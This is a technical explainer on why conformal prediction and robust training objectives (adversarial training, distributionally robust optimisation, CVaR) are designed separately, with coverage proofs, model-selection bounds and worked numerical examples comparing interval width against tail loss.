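# Conformal prediction and robust training: why the two are designed apart and what joining them requires

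## Conformal prediction and robust training as separate tools

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds a guaranteed error rate to a model's outputs. A classifier normally returns one label for an input, such as "fox squirrel" for a photograph. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, or an interval when the quantity is a number, that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%. Robust training is a family of methods for fitting the model itself. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training data, while robust training minimises a worst-case error, which may be the error on deliberately disturbed inputs, on data from a somewhat different source, or on the hardest few per cent of examples. A hospital that relies on a diagnostic model would want it to perform well on difficult patients and to come with an accurate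 measure of how uncertain each diagnosis is.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces conformal prediction to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou developed the split version in 2002, which is now the most widely used, and Glenn Shafer coined the name in December 2003. The method began as an addition to an existing learner, the support-vector machine, a classifier that worked well but gave no practical estimate of its accuracy. In a 1998 paper, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik modified it so that each prediction came with a measure of the evidence for it. Barber reproduces the first page of that paper in the tutorial *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal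 Prediction*.

### The split conformal recipe

Split conformal prediction starts with an already trained model and a calibration set of n labelled examples not used in training. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500 examples for an image classifier. The method also needs a score s(x, y), a number that is high when the candidate label y fits the input x badly. If the classifier outputs a probability for every class, the score can be one minus the probability of y. The user chooses α, the error rate to tolerate, and then proceeds as follows.

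1. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration examples.
2. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.
3. For a new input x, put every label y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold into the prediction set.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (99+1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for fox squirrel, 0.25 for grey squirrel and 0.12 for marmot, the prediction set is {fox squirrel, grey squirrel}. A clearer photograph with 0.97 for fox squirrel gets only that label, and a blurred one with about 0.2 for each of four animals gets all four.

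The "+1" in the rule corrects for the finite size of the calibration set. With 100 examples, the rule picks the 91st smallest score instead of the 90th, which would be the plain 90% quantile. With eight examples, it requires the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set must include every label. A prediction set with a 90% guarantee can therefore exclude labels only if there are at least nine calibration examples.

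What the recipe delivers is coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true label:

1 − α ≤ P(true label is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

In the example, coverage lies between 90% and 91%, because the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the calibration scores. (Only the upper bound needs a rule for breaking ties between scores.) This requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and Barber points out that draws without replacement from a fixed collection are too. Her counterexample is a time series whose values depend on one another, even if the series is stationary.

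The guarantee places no other condition on the data and none on the model, so a badly overfitted network and an excellent one both reach 90% coverage. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the technique as working "without any assumptions at all on the model".

Prediction sets with the same coverage guarantee can differ in how useful they are. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case of a score that is pure random noise. The set is then a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage. For 90% coverage on a problem with 1,000 classes, that means about 900 labels per photograph. A less extreme comparison comes from a simulation by Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), which Barber shows in her tutorial. Standard split conformal intervals around a random forest's point prediction covered 91.4% of cases, with an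 average length of 2.91. When the forest instead estimated a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome, and the score measured how far a value fell outside them, the intervals covered 91.06% of cases, with an average length of 1.99. The choice of what to train can therefore shorten the intervals by about a third without changing the guarantee. Any case for combining training and calibration rests on differences of this kind.

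The 90% coverage is also an average over inputs and calibration sets. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish this marginal coverage from calibration-conditional coverage, which must hold for the particular calibration set used. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, calibration-conditional coverage can be guaranteed only with high probability over the draw of that set.

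### Three robust objectives

Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on input x with true label y. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], in practice the average over the training examples. This average can be low even when the loss on a few examples is very high. Washington State University's *Yan Yan receives NSF CAREER Award for AI research* gives the example of a class whose mean grade is 90% although two students have zero, which is possible if, for example, the other 36 students all have 95%. Robust objectives replace the average with a quantity that the two failing students would strongly affect or even dominate.

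**Adversarial training** addresses disturbed inputs. In AIhub's *asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023), researchers describe adversarial examples as image changes too small for a person to notice that nonetheless make a classifier go wrong. Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) and Madry and colleagues (2018) made a standard approach, puts the worst such change inside the loss:

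min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the radius that limits its size. The formula describes a zero-sum game, since the attacker maximises the same loss that the learner minimises. EPFL's *Enhancing AI robustness for more secure and reliable systems* (2024) announced that researchers at the Swiss university had found a fundamental flaw in this long-standing formulation and had devised a replacement with a continuously adaptive attack.

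Training on this objective gives low loss on every input within distance ε of the data, provided that real attacks stay within that distance and that the inner maximum is the true one. The second condition is hard to meet because training a deep network normally relies on a search that finds a strong perturbation, but not necessarily the strongest. The AIhub researchers note that stronger attacks have often later defeated such defences, so they work on certified classifiers, which come with a mathematical proof that the prediction stays constant within a ball around the input.

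**Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO)** guards against a change in the data as a whole. The designer specifies an ambiguity set 𝒰, a collection of probability distributions near the observed data, and minimises the worst expected loss over it:

min over θ of sup over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

The symbol "sup" is the maximum, or the limit that the values approach if no single distribution attains it. Long and colleagues list the usual ways of defining 𝒰, which use the moments of the distributions, a statistical divergence such as Kullback–Leibler, or the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. If 𝒰 contains the distribution that the model will meet in use, the expected loss there cannot exceed the worst-case value. Long and colleagues stress that this condition is a stronger assumption than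 exchangeability, because choosing a set that contains the true distribution from a finite sample generally takes further knowledge about that distribution. A wider set is more likely to contain it but trains the model against more cases that never occur. Long and colleagues also cite a result of Gao that the radius of a Wasserstein ambiguity set balances the average loss against the variation of the loss, which links DRO to objectives that add a penalty for variance.

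**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** comes from finance and concerns the tail of the losses. For a fraction β between 0 and 1 it is the average loss over the worst β of cases. The usual formula for training is

min over θ and τ of τ + (1/β) · E[ max(ℓ(θ; x, y) − τ, 0) ]

At the minimum, τ is the boundary between the worst fraction β of the losses and the rest, and the second term adds the tail's average excess over that boundary. If each student's loss in the class of 38 is the number of percentage points they missed, the mean loss is 10. With β = 2/38, the CVaR is 100, the average loss of the two students who scored zero, and improvement among the other 36 would not lower it. Minimising CVaR controls the tail loss on new data if the new data follow the training distribution and the sample contains enough tail cases to estimate that loss. With β = 0.01, a training set of 10,000 examples has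 only 100 tail cases. CVaR is also a special case of DRO, because it equals the worst expected loss over all distributions that give no outcome more than 1/β times its original probability.

### The tools side by side

| | Split conformal prediction | Adversarial training | DRO | CVaR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | A trained model, a score, a calibration set, the error rate α | Training data, a radius ε | Training data, an ambiguity set | Training data, a tail fraction β |
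| Changes | The output, from one label to a set | The model's parameters | The model's parameters | The model's parameters |
| Acts | After training | During training | During training | During training |
| Controls | The probability that the set misses the true label | The loss on inputs perturbed within ε | The expected loss under every distribution in the set | The average loss over the worst β of cases |
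| Assumes | Calibration and new data are exchangeable | Attacks stay within ε; the search finds the worst one | The set contains the distribution met in use | New data follow the training distribution; the tail is well sampled |

A practitioner can train a network adversarially, freeze it, and then compute a conformal threshold on fresh calibration data. Because the conformal guarantee applies to any model, coverage on exchangeable data is still 90%. But an attacker who perturbs inputs after calibration breaks exchangeability, and the adversarial training does not repair the guarantee. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues (2022) with demonstrating that standard conformal prediction fails to keep valid coverage under bounded perturbations. Even without an attacker, this approach does not train the network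 to produce small prediction sets, because the robust loss has no term for set size and the parameters that determine it are frozen before the threshold is computed.

### Yan's statement of the gap

Yan Yan, a computer scientist at Washington State University, has worked on both kinds of method. *Enhance Robustness of Machine Learning with Improved Efficiency*, the abstract of his talk at the 2023 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, divides machine learning into three successive steps: building an objective, optimising it, and predicting with the result. Two of the papers he presented there concerned optimisation, including algorithms for min-max problems, of which DRO is one. The third concerned neighbourhood conformal prediction, a conformal method he applied after the model was trained. He measured efficiency by the speed of learning and the amount of data in the first two papers,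 and by the width of the predictions in the third.

A year later he described the separation itself as a problem. In the abstract of *Improve robustness of machine learning via efficient optimization and conformal prediction*, published in *AI Magazine* in May 2024, Yan writes that both kinds of tool provably improve robustness but that an "inevitable gap" remains when one tries to integrate them into an end-to-end deployment. He notes, for example, that robust objectives usually need carefully designed optimisation algorithms because they contain a maximum or other nested structure, "while CP treats ML models as black boxes". Those algorithms work inside the model, using the gradients of its loss. Conformal prediction uses only the model's output scores, so it fits any model but gives the training procedure nothing it can use.

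The article reports faster stochastic optimisation for robust objectives and a framework for analysing the expected size of conformal prediction sets in standard and adversarial settings. Joining conformal prediction and robust training is future work, which Yan says will mainly target "designing conformal robust objectives and their efficient optimization algorithms". The abstract gives no formula for a conformal robust objective. The ordinary reading of the term is a training objective that would optimise robustness and a conformal guarantee together, but this does not specify which of the worst cases above the objective should cover, or whether the guarantee should come from the training itself or from a later calibration.

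The US National Science Foundation (NSF) now funds part of the programme through a grant to Yan, *Integrating Conformal Prediction into Machine Learning for Provably Safe Deployment*, which runs from June 2025 to May 2030 and is worth an estimated $600,000. The research areas NSF lists include training objectives and optimisation algorithms for "conformally training" deep classifiers to produce small prediction sets. They also include language models, but no worst-case loss of the kind in the table.

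The closest work by Yan's own group to a conformal robust objective deals with a different kind of robustness, to wrong labels in the training data. *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, with Yan as a co-author) adds one term to an ordinary classification loss. For each training example, the method computes a margin, which is the model's probability for the recorded label minus its highest probability for any other label. It then takes a conformal quantile of the margins in each batch and gives little weight to examples below it, on the reasoning that a low margin often means the example is mislabelled. Across five base methods and six benchmarks, the added term raised accuracy by up to 3.39% and reduced the size of conformal prediction sets by up to 20.44%. Accuracy rose in every combination tested, and set size fell in nearly all of them.

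This method gives less weight to the examples that CVaR concentrates on. A loss function does not distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones, so an objective that is robust to one can be fragile to the other, and a designer has to decide which to expect. Shi and colleagues state that their method constructs no prediction sets and gives no coverage guarantee at the time of use. They compute their quantile from the same noisy examples that the next training step fits, whereas split conformal prediction computes its threshold from examples that had no influence on the model.

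## Why the coverage proof needs the model to be fixed

The coverage guarantee holds for any model, but only if training does not use the calibration examples. The proof has five steps, and only steps 1 and 2 require the model to be fixed.

### The rank argument

Let s(x, y) be a score computed from a trained model. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the n calibration examples with their true labels, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new example with its true label, which the user does not know. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the threshold, so coverage depends only on these n + 1 scores. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

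1. Hold the model fixed. The score is then a single unchanging function, and every example, whether old or new, goes through that same function.
2. The calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. Applying the same function to each of them preserves this property, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.
3. Sort all n + 1 scores from smallest to largest. By exchangeability, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1.
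4. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so that the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. Sₙ₊₁ is at or below this threshold exactly when its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower.
5. The probability of a rank of k or lower is k/(n+1), and this is the coverage.

Rounding up makes k at least (n+1)(1−α) and less than one above it. Dividing by n + 1 gives the two bounds:

1 − α ≤ k/(n+1) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1)

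For α = 0.1, coverage is therefore exactly 90% with 99 calibration examples and 91/101, or about 90.1%, with 100.

Step 4 compares two lists, one with the new score and one without. If Sₙ₊₁ has rank k or lower in the full list, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it lies below the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls this the "replacement lemma". The recipe includes the "+1" because the user wants a quantile of a list that includes the unknown score, and a slightly higher quantile of the known scores has the same effect.

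Ties can only raise coverage, so they affect only the upper bound. That bound then needs an extra term equal to the probability that the new score matches one of the calibration scores. For example, if a model gives every label the same score, every prediction set contains every label and coverage is 100%. Breaking ties at random removes the problem.

The upper bound also implies that the intervals of a poor regression model, though wide, are no wider than its errors require.

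If the calibration examples had influenced the model, swapping one of them with the new example would change the score function. Step 2 would then fail, and so would the rest of the proof.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Yan's remark that conformal prediction treats models as black boxes can mean that whoever computes the prediction sets does not need to see the model's weights, gradients or architecture (access), or that the model does not depend on the calibration data (independence). Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024) use both ideas within a few paragraphs of *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, where they recommend the split method for "*any*, potentially black-box, model" and require the calibration set to be disjoint from the training set.

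The only thing the proof assumes about the model is that it is independent of the calibration data. A score can therefore use the activations of a hidden layer or the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, because once training has ended it is still a fixed function of x and y, and all five steps of the proof hold. Limiting access to the model does not protect the guarantee. If a team buys access to only a model's outputs and calibrates it on a public data set that the supplier used for training, the guarantee no longer holds, and the team may be unable to find out.

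*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives two versions of the condition. The simpler version requires the calibration data and the new example to be exchangeable with each other and independent of the training data. The weaker version requires only that the calibration data and the new example be exchangeable conditional on the training data. A random split of one exchangeable collection satisfies the weaker version.

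Keeping the files separate is therefore not always enough. Suppose a hospital has several scans of each patient and puts some in the training set and others in the calibration set. The two sets share no scans, but the model has already learned from the patients in the calibration set and not from future patients, so the calibration scores will tend to be too low.

The simpler version also allows the training data to come from a different distribution, which matters because robust training often changes the data. An engineer can train adversarially, minimise CVaR, use synthetic images, or stop the optimiser before it converges, and fresh calibration examples will still give the usual guarantee on ordinary data.

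A training algorithm can compute gradients of a conformal quantity without invalidating the coverage proof, provided that the final calibration uses separate data. Access is therefore not the obstacle to joining the two tools.

### A model that memorises its data

Suppose a regression model stores every training pair and, for a new input, returns the outcome of the nearest stored input. If no two stored inputs are the same, the model is exactly right on every training pair, because the stored input nearest to each training input is that input itself.

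If a model fits its training data exactly and is then calibrated on the same data, with absolute error as the score, every calibration score is zero and so is the threshold. The interval for a new input is then a single point, the prediction itself. A continuous outcome has zero probability of falling exactly on that point, so the nominal 90% interval has 0% coverage. Adding more training examples would not help if the model fits those exactly too.

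With fresh calibration data, the same model reaches 90% coverage, but its poor design makes the intervals wider. Suppose the outcomes follow a smooth curve plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the stored inputs lie so close together that the curve hardly changes between neighbours. The prediction error then combines the noise in the stored outcome with the noise in the new one. Its standard deviation is about 1.41σ, so a 90% interval must extend about 2.33σ to each side. A model that had learned the curve exactly would need 1.64σ, so memorising makes the intervals about 41% wider.

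Most models fall somewhere between memorising the data and learning the curve. Barber describes the trade-off for regression. Fitting and calibrating on all n examples gives a more accurate model, but its errors on those examples are too small to serve as a margin. Holding out half the examples for calibration gives errors that represent those on new data, but the model is less accurate. The gap between training errors and errors on new data depends on how much the model overfits, which is hard to establish in advance for a large network, so no standard correction exists.

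### Choosing among 100 models

A model can also come to depend on the calibration data after training. Suppose a team has 100 trained models and 1,000 calibration points that weren't used to train any of them. The team computes a conformal threshold for each model and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. Each model, taken alone, has 90% coverage, but the chosen model may have less because the team used the calibration data to choose it.

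A threshold computed from 1,000 calibration points varies by chance. When a model's errors on those points happen to be unusually small, its threshold comes out a little low and its intervals are narrower. Picking the narrowest intervals therefore favours models whose thresholds are too low. If all 100 models were equally good and their scores were independent, the expected coverage of the chosen model would be about 87.5%. Real models tend to have large errors on the same examples, so their thresholds rise and fall together and coverage usually falls by less.

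Other selection rules can also break the coverage guarantee. In an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a user chooses between only two models by their squared error on the calibration set, and the reader must explain why coverage is no longer guaranteed. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains that the choice depends on the calibration points but not on the test point, so the calibration and test points are no longer exchangeable once the choice is known.

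Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, bound the loss of coverage. The crudest argument adds up the candidates' error rates and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − Kα for K models, which is negative with 100 models and α = 0.1. They obtain a much better bound from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For n independent draws, the probability that the sample's distribution function differs from the true one by more than t at some point is at most 2·exp(−2nt²).

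Applied to the scores of each model in turn, the inequality gives K failure probabilities. Their sum, 2K·exp(−2nt²), bounds the probability that it fails for at least one model. Setting this sum equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for t gives

t = √( log(2K/δ) / (2n) )

With K = 100, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, t is √(8.29/2,000), or about 0.064. The team can be 95% confident that the chosen model's coverage is, at worst, just under 84%. Because the bound holds for all 100 models at once and at every threshold, it applies however the team chooses the model. But it requires independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

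The bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly, from 0.055 for ten candidates to 0.080 for 10,000. Even a single model fixed in advance may lose some coverage, because its calibration set may be unrepresentative. For a single model, Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, quote a bound of √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) from earlier work by Vovk, which comes to 0.039 here. Searching through 100 models raises the bound on lost coverage by about 0.026.

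Robust training involves many such choices. An engineer may train ten networks with different perturbation radii, compare the sizes of their prediction sets on the calibration data, and keep the best. The chosen radius then depends on the calibration data, even though no network was trained on that data. Fitting the network's weights to the calibration set by gradient descent selects from a continuum of models instead of ten. K is then infinite, so the formula gives no guarantee, and a bound that holds for all models at once needs some limit on the complexity of the model class.

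Changing α after seeing the prediction sets is another form of selection. A user who finds the 95% sets too large and switches to 90% has chosen the error rate based on the data. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses the same inequality to construct sets whose coverage holds for every α simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can choose α after seeing the sets.

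With enough data, a model can be selected without losing coverage. Yang and Kuchibhotla propose a three-way split: train the candidates on one part, choose among them on another, and compute the threshold for the chosen model on the rest. Given the data used for training and choosing, the chosen model is fixed, so the rank argument applies without any loss of coverage. The drawbacks are a smaller calibration set and a width that is only approximately the smallest. Under continuity conditions on the scores, the excess width shrinks at the same rate as the coverage loss of the two-way split. For teams without enough data for a third part, *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* offers ModSel-CP, a special case of full conformal prediction that restores the coverage guarantee by including the test point in the choice of model.

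### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, uses every labelled example for both training and calibration. It keeps its coverage guarantee by treating the new example the same way. For a new input x, the procedure is as follows.

1. Pick a candidate label y and add the pair (x, y) to the n labelled examples.
2. Train the model from scratch on all n + 1 examples.
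3. Compute the score of each of the n + 1 examples under this model.
4. Keep y if the score of (x, y) is at or below the k-th smallest of the n + 1 scores, with k as before.
5. Repeat for every other candidate label.

In the run with the true label, the model trains on n + 1 exchangeable examples, and the new one has no special role. The model may overfit, but it overfits the new example as much as the others. The scores are therefore exchangeable and the rank of the new score is uniform, so the true label stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α. The runs with wrong labels affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

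The argument requires a symmetric training procedure instead of a fixed model. The procedure must give the same result whatever the order of the examples, so it can't, for instance, give extra weight to the last one in the file.

A valid interval can again be useless. If the model is the memorising regression described above, it also stores each candidate pair. Every score is then zero in every run, so no candidate is rejected and the interval is the whole real line. Coverage has gone from 0% to 100%, but neither interval is informative. A deep network that fits its training data almost perfectly comes close to this when the score is its error on those data. Scoring each example against a model trained on the others avoids the problem but requires even more training.

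The number of training runs rules the method out for most deep networks. Barber notes that the algorithm must run again for every new input and every possible label. Ten classes and 1,000 new images would require 10,000 runs, which would take one machine almost 14 months at an hour each. Adversarial training would make each run longer. When the outcome is a real number, there are infinitely many candidates. Practitioners often try only a grid of values. No theory supports this, but a version that also rounds the training outcomes recovers the coverage guarantee. For a few simple models, such as the lasso (a form of linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero), statisticians have found shortcuts that avoid most of the refitting.

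Cross-conformal prediction offers a compromise through cross-validation. It divides the data into folds, trains one model without each fold, and scores every example with the model that did not train on it. The prediction set includes a candidate label unless its score is higher than nearly all of these scores. Because the models share most of their training data, the scores are not exchangeable as the rank argument requires, and the guarantee falls from 1 − α to roughly 1 − 2α. If the training algorithm is stable, meaning that leaving out one example barely changes its predictions, the related jackknife+ method for regression has coverage close to 1 − α. The table compares the options for 2,000 labelled examples, ten classes, 1,000 new inputs and α = 0.1.

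| Method | Training runs | Examples per run | Guaranteed average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on the training data | 1 | 2,000 | None |
| Split conformal, half held out | 1 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Cross-conformal, ten folds | 10 | 1,800 | 79% |
| Cross-conformal, leaving out one example at a time | 2,000 | 1,999 | 80% |
| Full conformal | 10,000 | 2,001 | 90% |

### Coverage for one calibration set

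The 90% in the split conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, whereas a deployed system uses only one. When the data are independent draws from one distribution, keeping the model fixed lets us calculate exactly how coverage varies from one calibration set to another.

Let F(t) be the probability that a new example's score is at most t, which is the coverage of a threshold of t. If the scores are continuous, F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, so its coverage is the k-th smallest of these n values, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. This distribution depends only on n and k, not on the model or the data distribution. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, the mean coverage is 1 − α and the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2).

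For n = 99 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give less than 85%. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, to 0.0095 for 999 examples and 0.003 for 9,999.

A user who wants calibration-conditional coverage with high probability, which Long and colleagues call a two-level guarantee, only needs to raise the threshold. With 99 calibration examples, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th ensures at least 90% coverage for more than 95% of calibration sets. This also raises average coverage to 95% and makes the prediction sets larger.

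The Beta distribution also gives tighter figures for model selection than the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound. With 1,000 calibration points and one fixed model, coverage falls more than 0.016 below 90% for only one calibration set in twenty, compared with 0.039 under the general bound. For 100 models, allowing a risk of 0.05/100 for each, the loss is about 0.034 instead of 0.064. The general bound is looser because it covers every possible threshold, while the team uses only one per model.

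Full conformal prediction has no such distribution. Its scores all come from a model trained on the whole data set, so they are not independent even when the examples are. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that, whenever the inputs have a continuous distribution, some score function makes the method fail completely on roughly a fraction α of data sets. For α = 0.1, about 10% of data sets lead to prediction sets that always miss the true label and the rest lead to sets that always contain it, so average coverage is still 90%. This score function is highly artificial. According to the textbook, ordinary scores should behave better, but no general theorem guarantees it.

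### What fixing the model buys and costs

Keeping the model fixed during calibration lets an engineer treat training as a separate problem. She can replace an ordinary loss with a robust one, or change the architecture, without proving anything new about coverage. Calibration only requires running the model once over the calibration examples and sorting the resulting scores. If the required error rate later changes for reasons unrelated to the data, she can read a new threshold off the same sorted scores.

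The most obvious drawback is that holding out calibration data leaves less for training. Losing 1,000 examples hardly matters when there are a million training images, but a hospital with 2,000 patients would lose half its training data. Each time someone adjusts the model based on the prediction sets, the guarantee also requires either a fresh calibration sample or an allowance like the ones above. And because the guarantee is an average over inputs, it can hold even when coverage is poor for a particular group of patients.

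Another drawback of keeping the model fixed is that calibration can adjust only one number, the threshold. The threshold determines how far down the model's ranking of labels each prediction set extends, but it cannot change the ranking. If a network with 1,000 classes ranks the true label of a photograph 40th, any prediction set that includes that label must contain at least 40 labels. Reducing that minimum requires changing the ranking through training.

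## What a robust loss does and does not say about prediction sets

Robust training can change how a model ranks labels, but it does not optimize the size of prediction sets. It minimizes an average loss under some worst case, while set size depends on a quantile of the scores. A model can therefore have a lower average loss than another model and still have a higher score quantile.

### Quantiles and averages

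Let q be the 1 − α quantile of the true label's score, meaning the value that this score stays at or below with probability 1 − α. With a large calibration set, the conformal threshold is close to q, and the expected size of a classifier's prediction sets is close to

E[set size] = Σ over labels y of P( s(X, y) ≤ q )

*Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (Shi, Shahrokhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a smoothed version of this expression as a training loss. The true labels affect it mainly through q, and the wrong labels through how many have scores no higher than q. In regression with absolute error as the score, every interval is the prediction plus or minus q, so q alone determines the width.

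Minimising CVaR can favour a regression model with wider prediction intervals. For example, suppose model C has an error of 3 on 95% of cases and 4 on the other 5%, while model D has an error of 1 on 92% of cases and 10 on the other 8%. The worst tenth of C's cases consists of the 5% with an error of 4 and another 5% with an error of 3, so its mean error is 3.5. For D, the mean error of the worst tenth is (0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 1)/0.1 = 8.2. Minimising CVaR with β = 0.1 therefore selects C. But the 90% interval is the prediction ±3 for C and only ±1 for D, because D's large errors all fall within the 10% of cases that the interval may miss. Ordinary training on the mean error, which is 3.05 for C and 1.72 for D, would have selected D.

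D's advantage depends on its large errors making up only 8% of examples, less than the 10% that intervals with 90% coverage can miss. If the user asks for 95% coverage, D's half-width rises to 10, while C's is at most 4. Even at 90%, D can lose its advantage when the calibration set is small. With 99 calibration examples, D's threshold equals 10 whenever ten or more of them come from the bad 8%. This happens for about 27% of calibration sets, so D's half-width averages about 3.4, slightly more than C's 3.03. With 999 examples it happens for only about 1%, and D's average falls to about 1.1. A heavy tail just beyond the quantile makes the threshold unstable, so CVaR gives some information about interval width when calibration data are scarce.

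Classification has a further mismatch between the loss and the prediction sets. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, so it does not depend on how the model divides the rest among the wrong labels. Suppose classifiers E and F both give the true label a probability of 0.4 on every example, but E puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong label and F puts 0.1 on each of six wrong labels. They have the same mean loss, the same CVaR and the same worst-case loss over any reweighting of the examples. With one minus the probability as the score, both get a threshold of 0.6, but E's prediction sets contain two labels and F's contain one. Giving hard examples more weight in the loss cannot distinguish these models, because they differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong labels.

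### When the model with wider intervals is better

Coverage depends on how often prediction sets miss the true value, not on how far they miss it. Suppose the errors of C and D are in milligrams of an anaesthetic, and a patient can tolerate a dosing error of up to 5 milligrams. C harms no one, while D harms 8% of patients. D's 90% intervals are valid and narrow, but they don't show how far off those harmful doses are.

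The formula for CVaR shows how the two criteria are related. With β = α, the first term, τ, is exactly the half-width of the interval, and the second is the average overshoot beyond it, multiplied by 1/β:

- C: 3 + 10 × (0.05 × 1) = 3.5
- D: 1 + 10 × (0.08 × 9) = 8.2

A conformal comparison uses only the first term, the half-width, and drops the second, the average overshoot. CVaR adds the two, giving the overshoot a weight of 1/β, which is 10 here. Other weights are possible. With a weight of c, C's total is 3 + 0.05c and D's is 1 + 0.72c, so D is better when c is below about 3 and C is better above that. A weight below 3 may suit an application where staff have to act on the whole interval and a rare large error does little more harm than a small one. The choice depends on how much harm errors do in the application, which cannot be determined from the coverage level or the training data.

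### Small divergence balls and the variance of the loss

How far a robust objective departs from the ordinary average depends on how much it guards against. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, worked this out for one common kind of DRO. Their ambiguity set contains the reweightings of the n training examples that lie close to equal weights. If the weights are p₁, …, pₙ, closeness means

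(1/n) · Σ ½(n·pᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ/n

where the left side is a χ²-divergence and ρ is a constant that the designer chooses. For small balls of this kind, the worst-case mean loss is approximately

mean loss + √( 2ρ · Var(loss) / n )

with both the mean and the variance taken over the training sample. Researchers call this variance regularisation, although the penalty is on the standard deviation.

The penalty above follows from writing each weight as 1/n + uᵢ. The changes uᵢ must add up to zero, and the limit on the divergence caps the sum of their squares at 2ρ/n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted mean can increase by at most this penalty, and it reaches that maximum when each uᵢ is proportional to that example's loss minus the average loss. The formula is exact unless this would make a weight negative, which can happen when an example's loss is far below the average. The true worst-case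 increase is then slightly smaller.

For losses in a range of width M, the formula is never below the worst-case mean and exceeds it by at most 2Mρ/n. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that the formula is exact with probability at least 1 − exp(−nσ²/(36M²)) once n is at least M² times the largest of 24ρ/σ², 16/σ² and 1, where σ² is the population variance of the loss. This result therefore requires the losses to vary enough relative to their range.

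The advantage of the worst-case form is that it is easier to minimise. The standard deviation of a loss is generally not a convex function of the parameters, even when the loss is convex, so minimising the penalised form directly can end in a poor local minimum. When the loss is convex, the worst-case form is a maximum of convex functions and is therefore convex too. In the classification experiments, the robust models did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones.

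Models C and D show how a ball of this size affects the choice of model. Their standard deviations are 0.22 and 2.44. With n = 2,000 and ρ = 3, which satisfies the conditions for both, the multiplier √(2ρ/n) is 0.055. The objective is 3.06 for C and 1.85 for D, so D is still preferred, as it was on the plain mean. The order reverses only when the multiplier reaches about 0.6, which requires a divergence radius of 0.18, roughly 120 times the radius here. CVaR with β = 0.1 corresponds to weights that reach a divergence of 4.5. In this example, then, strong robustness causes the conflict with interval width, while a mild variance penalty has little effect on the ordering.

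### Coverage from a worst-case average

A low robust loss does imply some coverage. If a score S is never negative, then S is at least t whenever it exceeds t, so its mean is at least t times the probability of exceeding t. Rearranged, this is Markov's inequality:

P(S > t) ≤ E[S] / t

Suppose the training loss is also the score, and its worst-case mean over an ambiguity set is 0.5. A threshold of t = 5 then gives a miss probability of at most 0.5/5 = 10%, so the prediction sets have at least 90% coverage under every distribution in the ambiguity set, without a calibration step. For adversarial training, the score S is the loss after the worst perturbation within the radius, and the same argument gives at least 90% coverage against all those perturbations at once.

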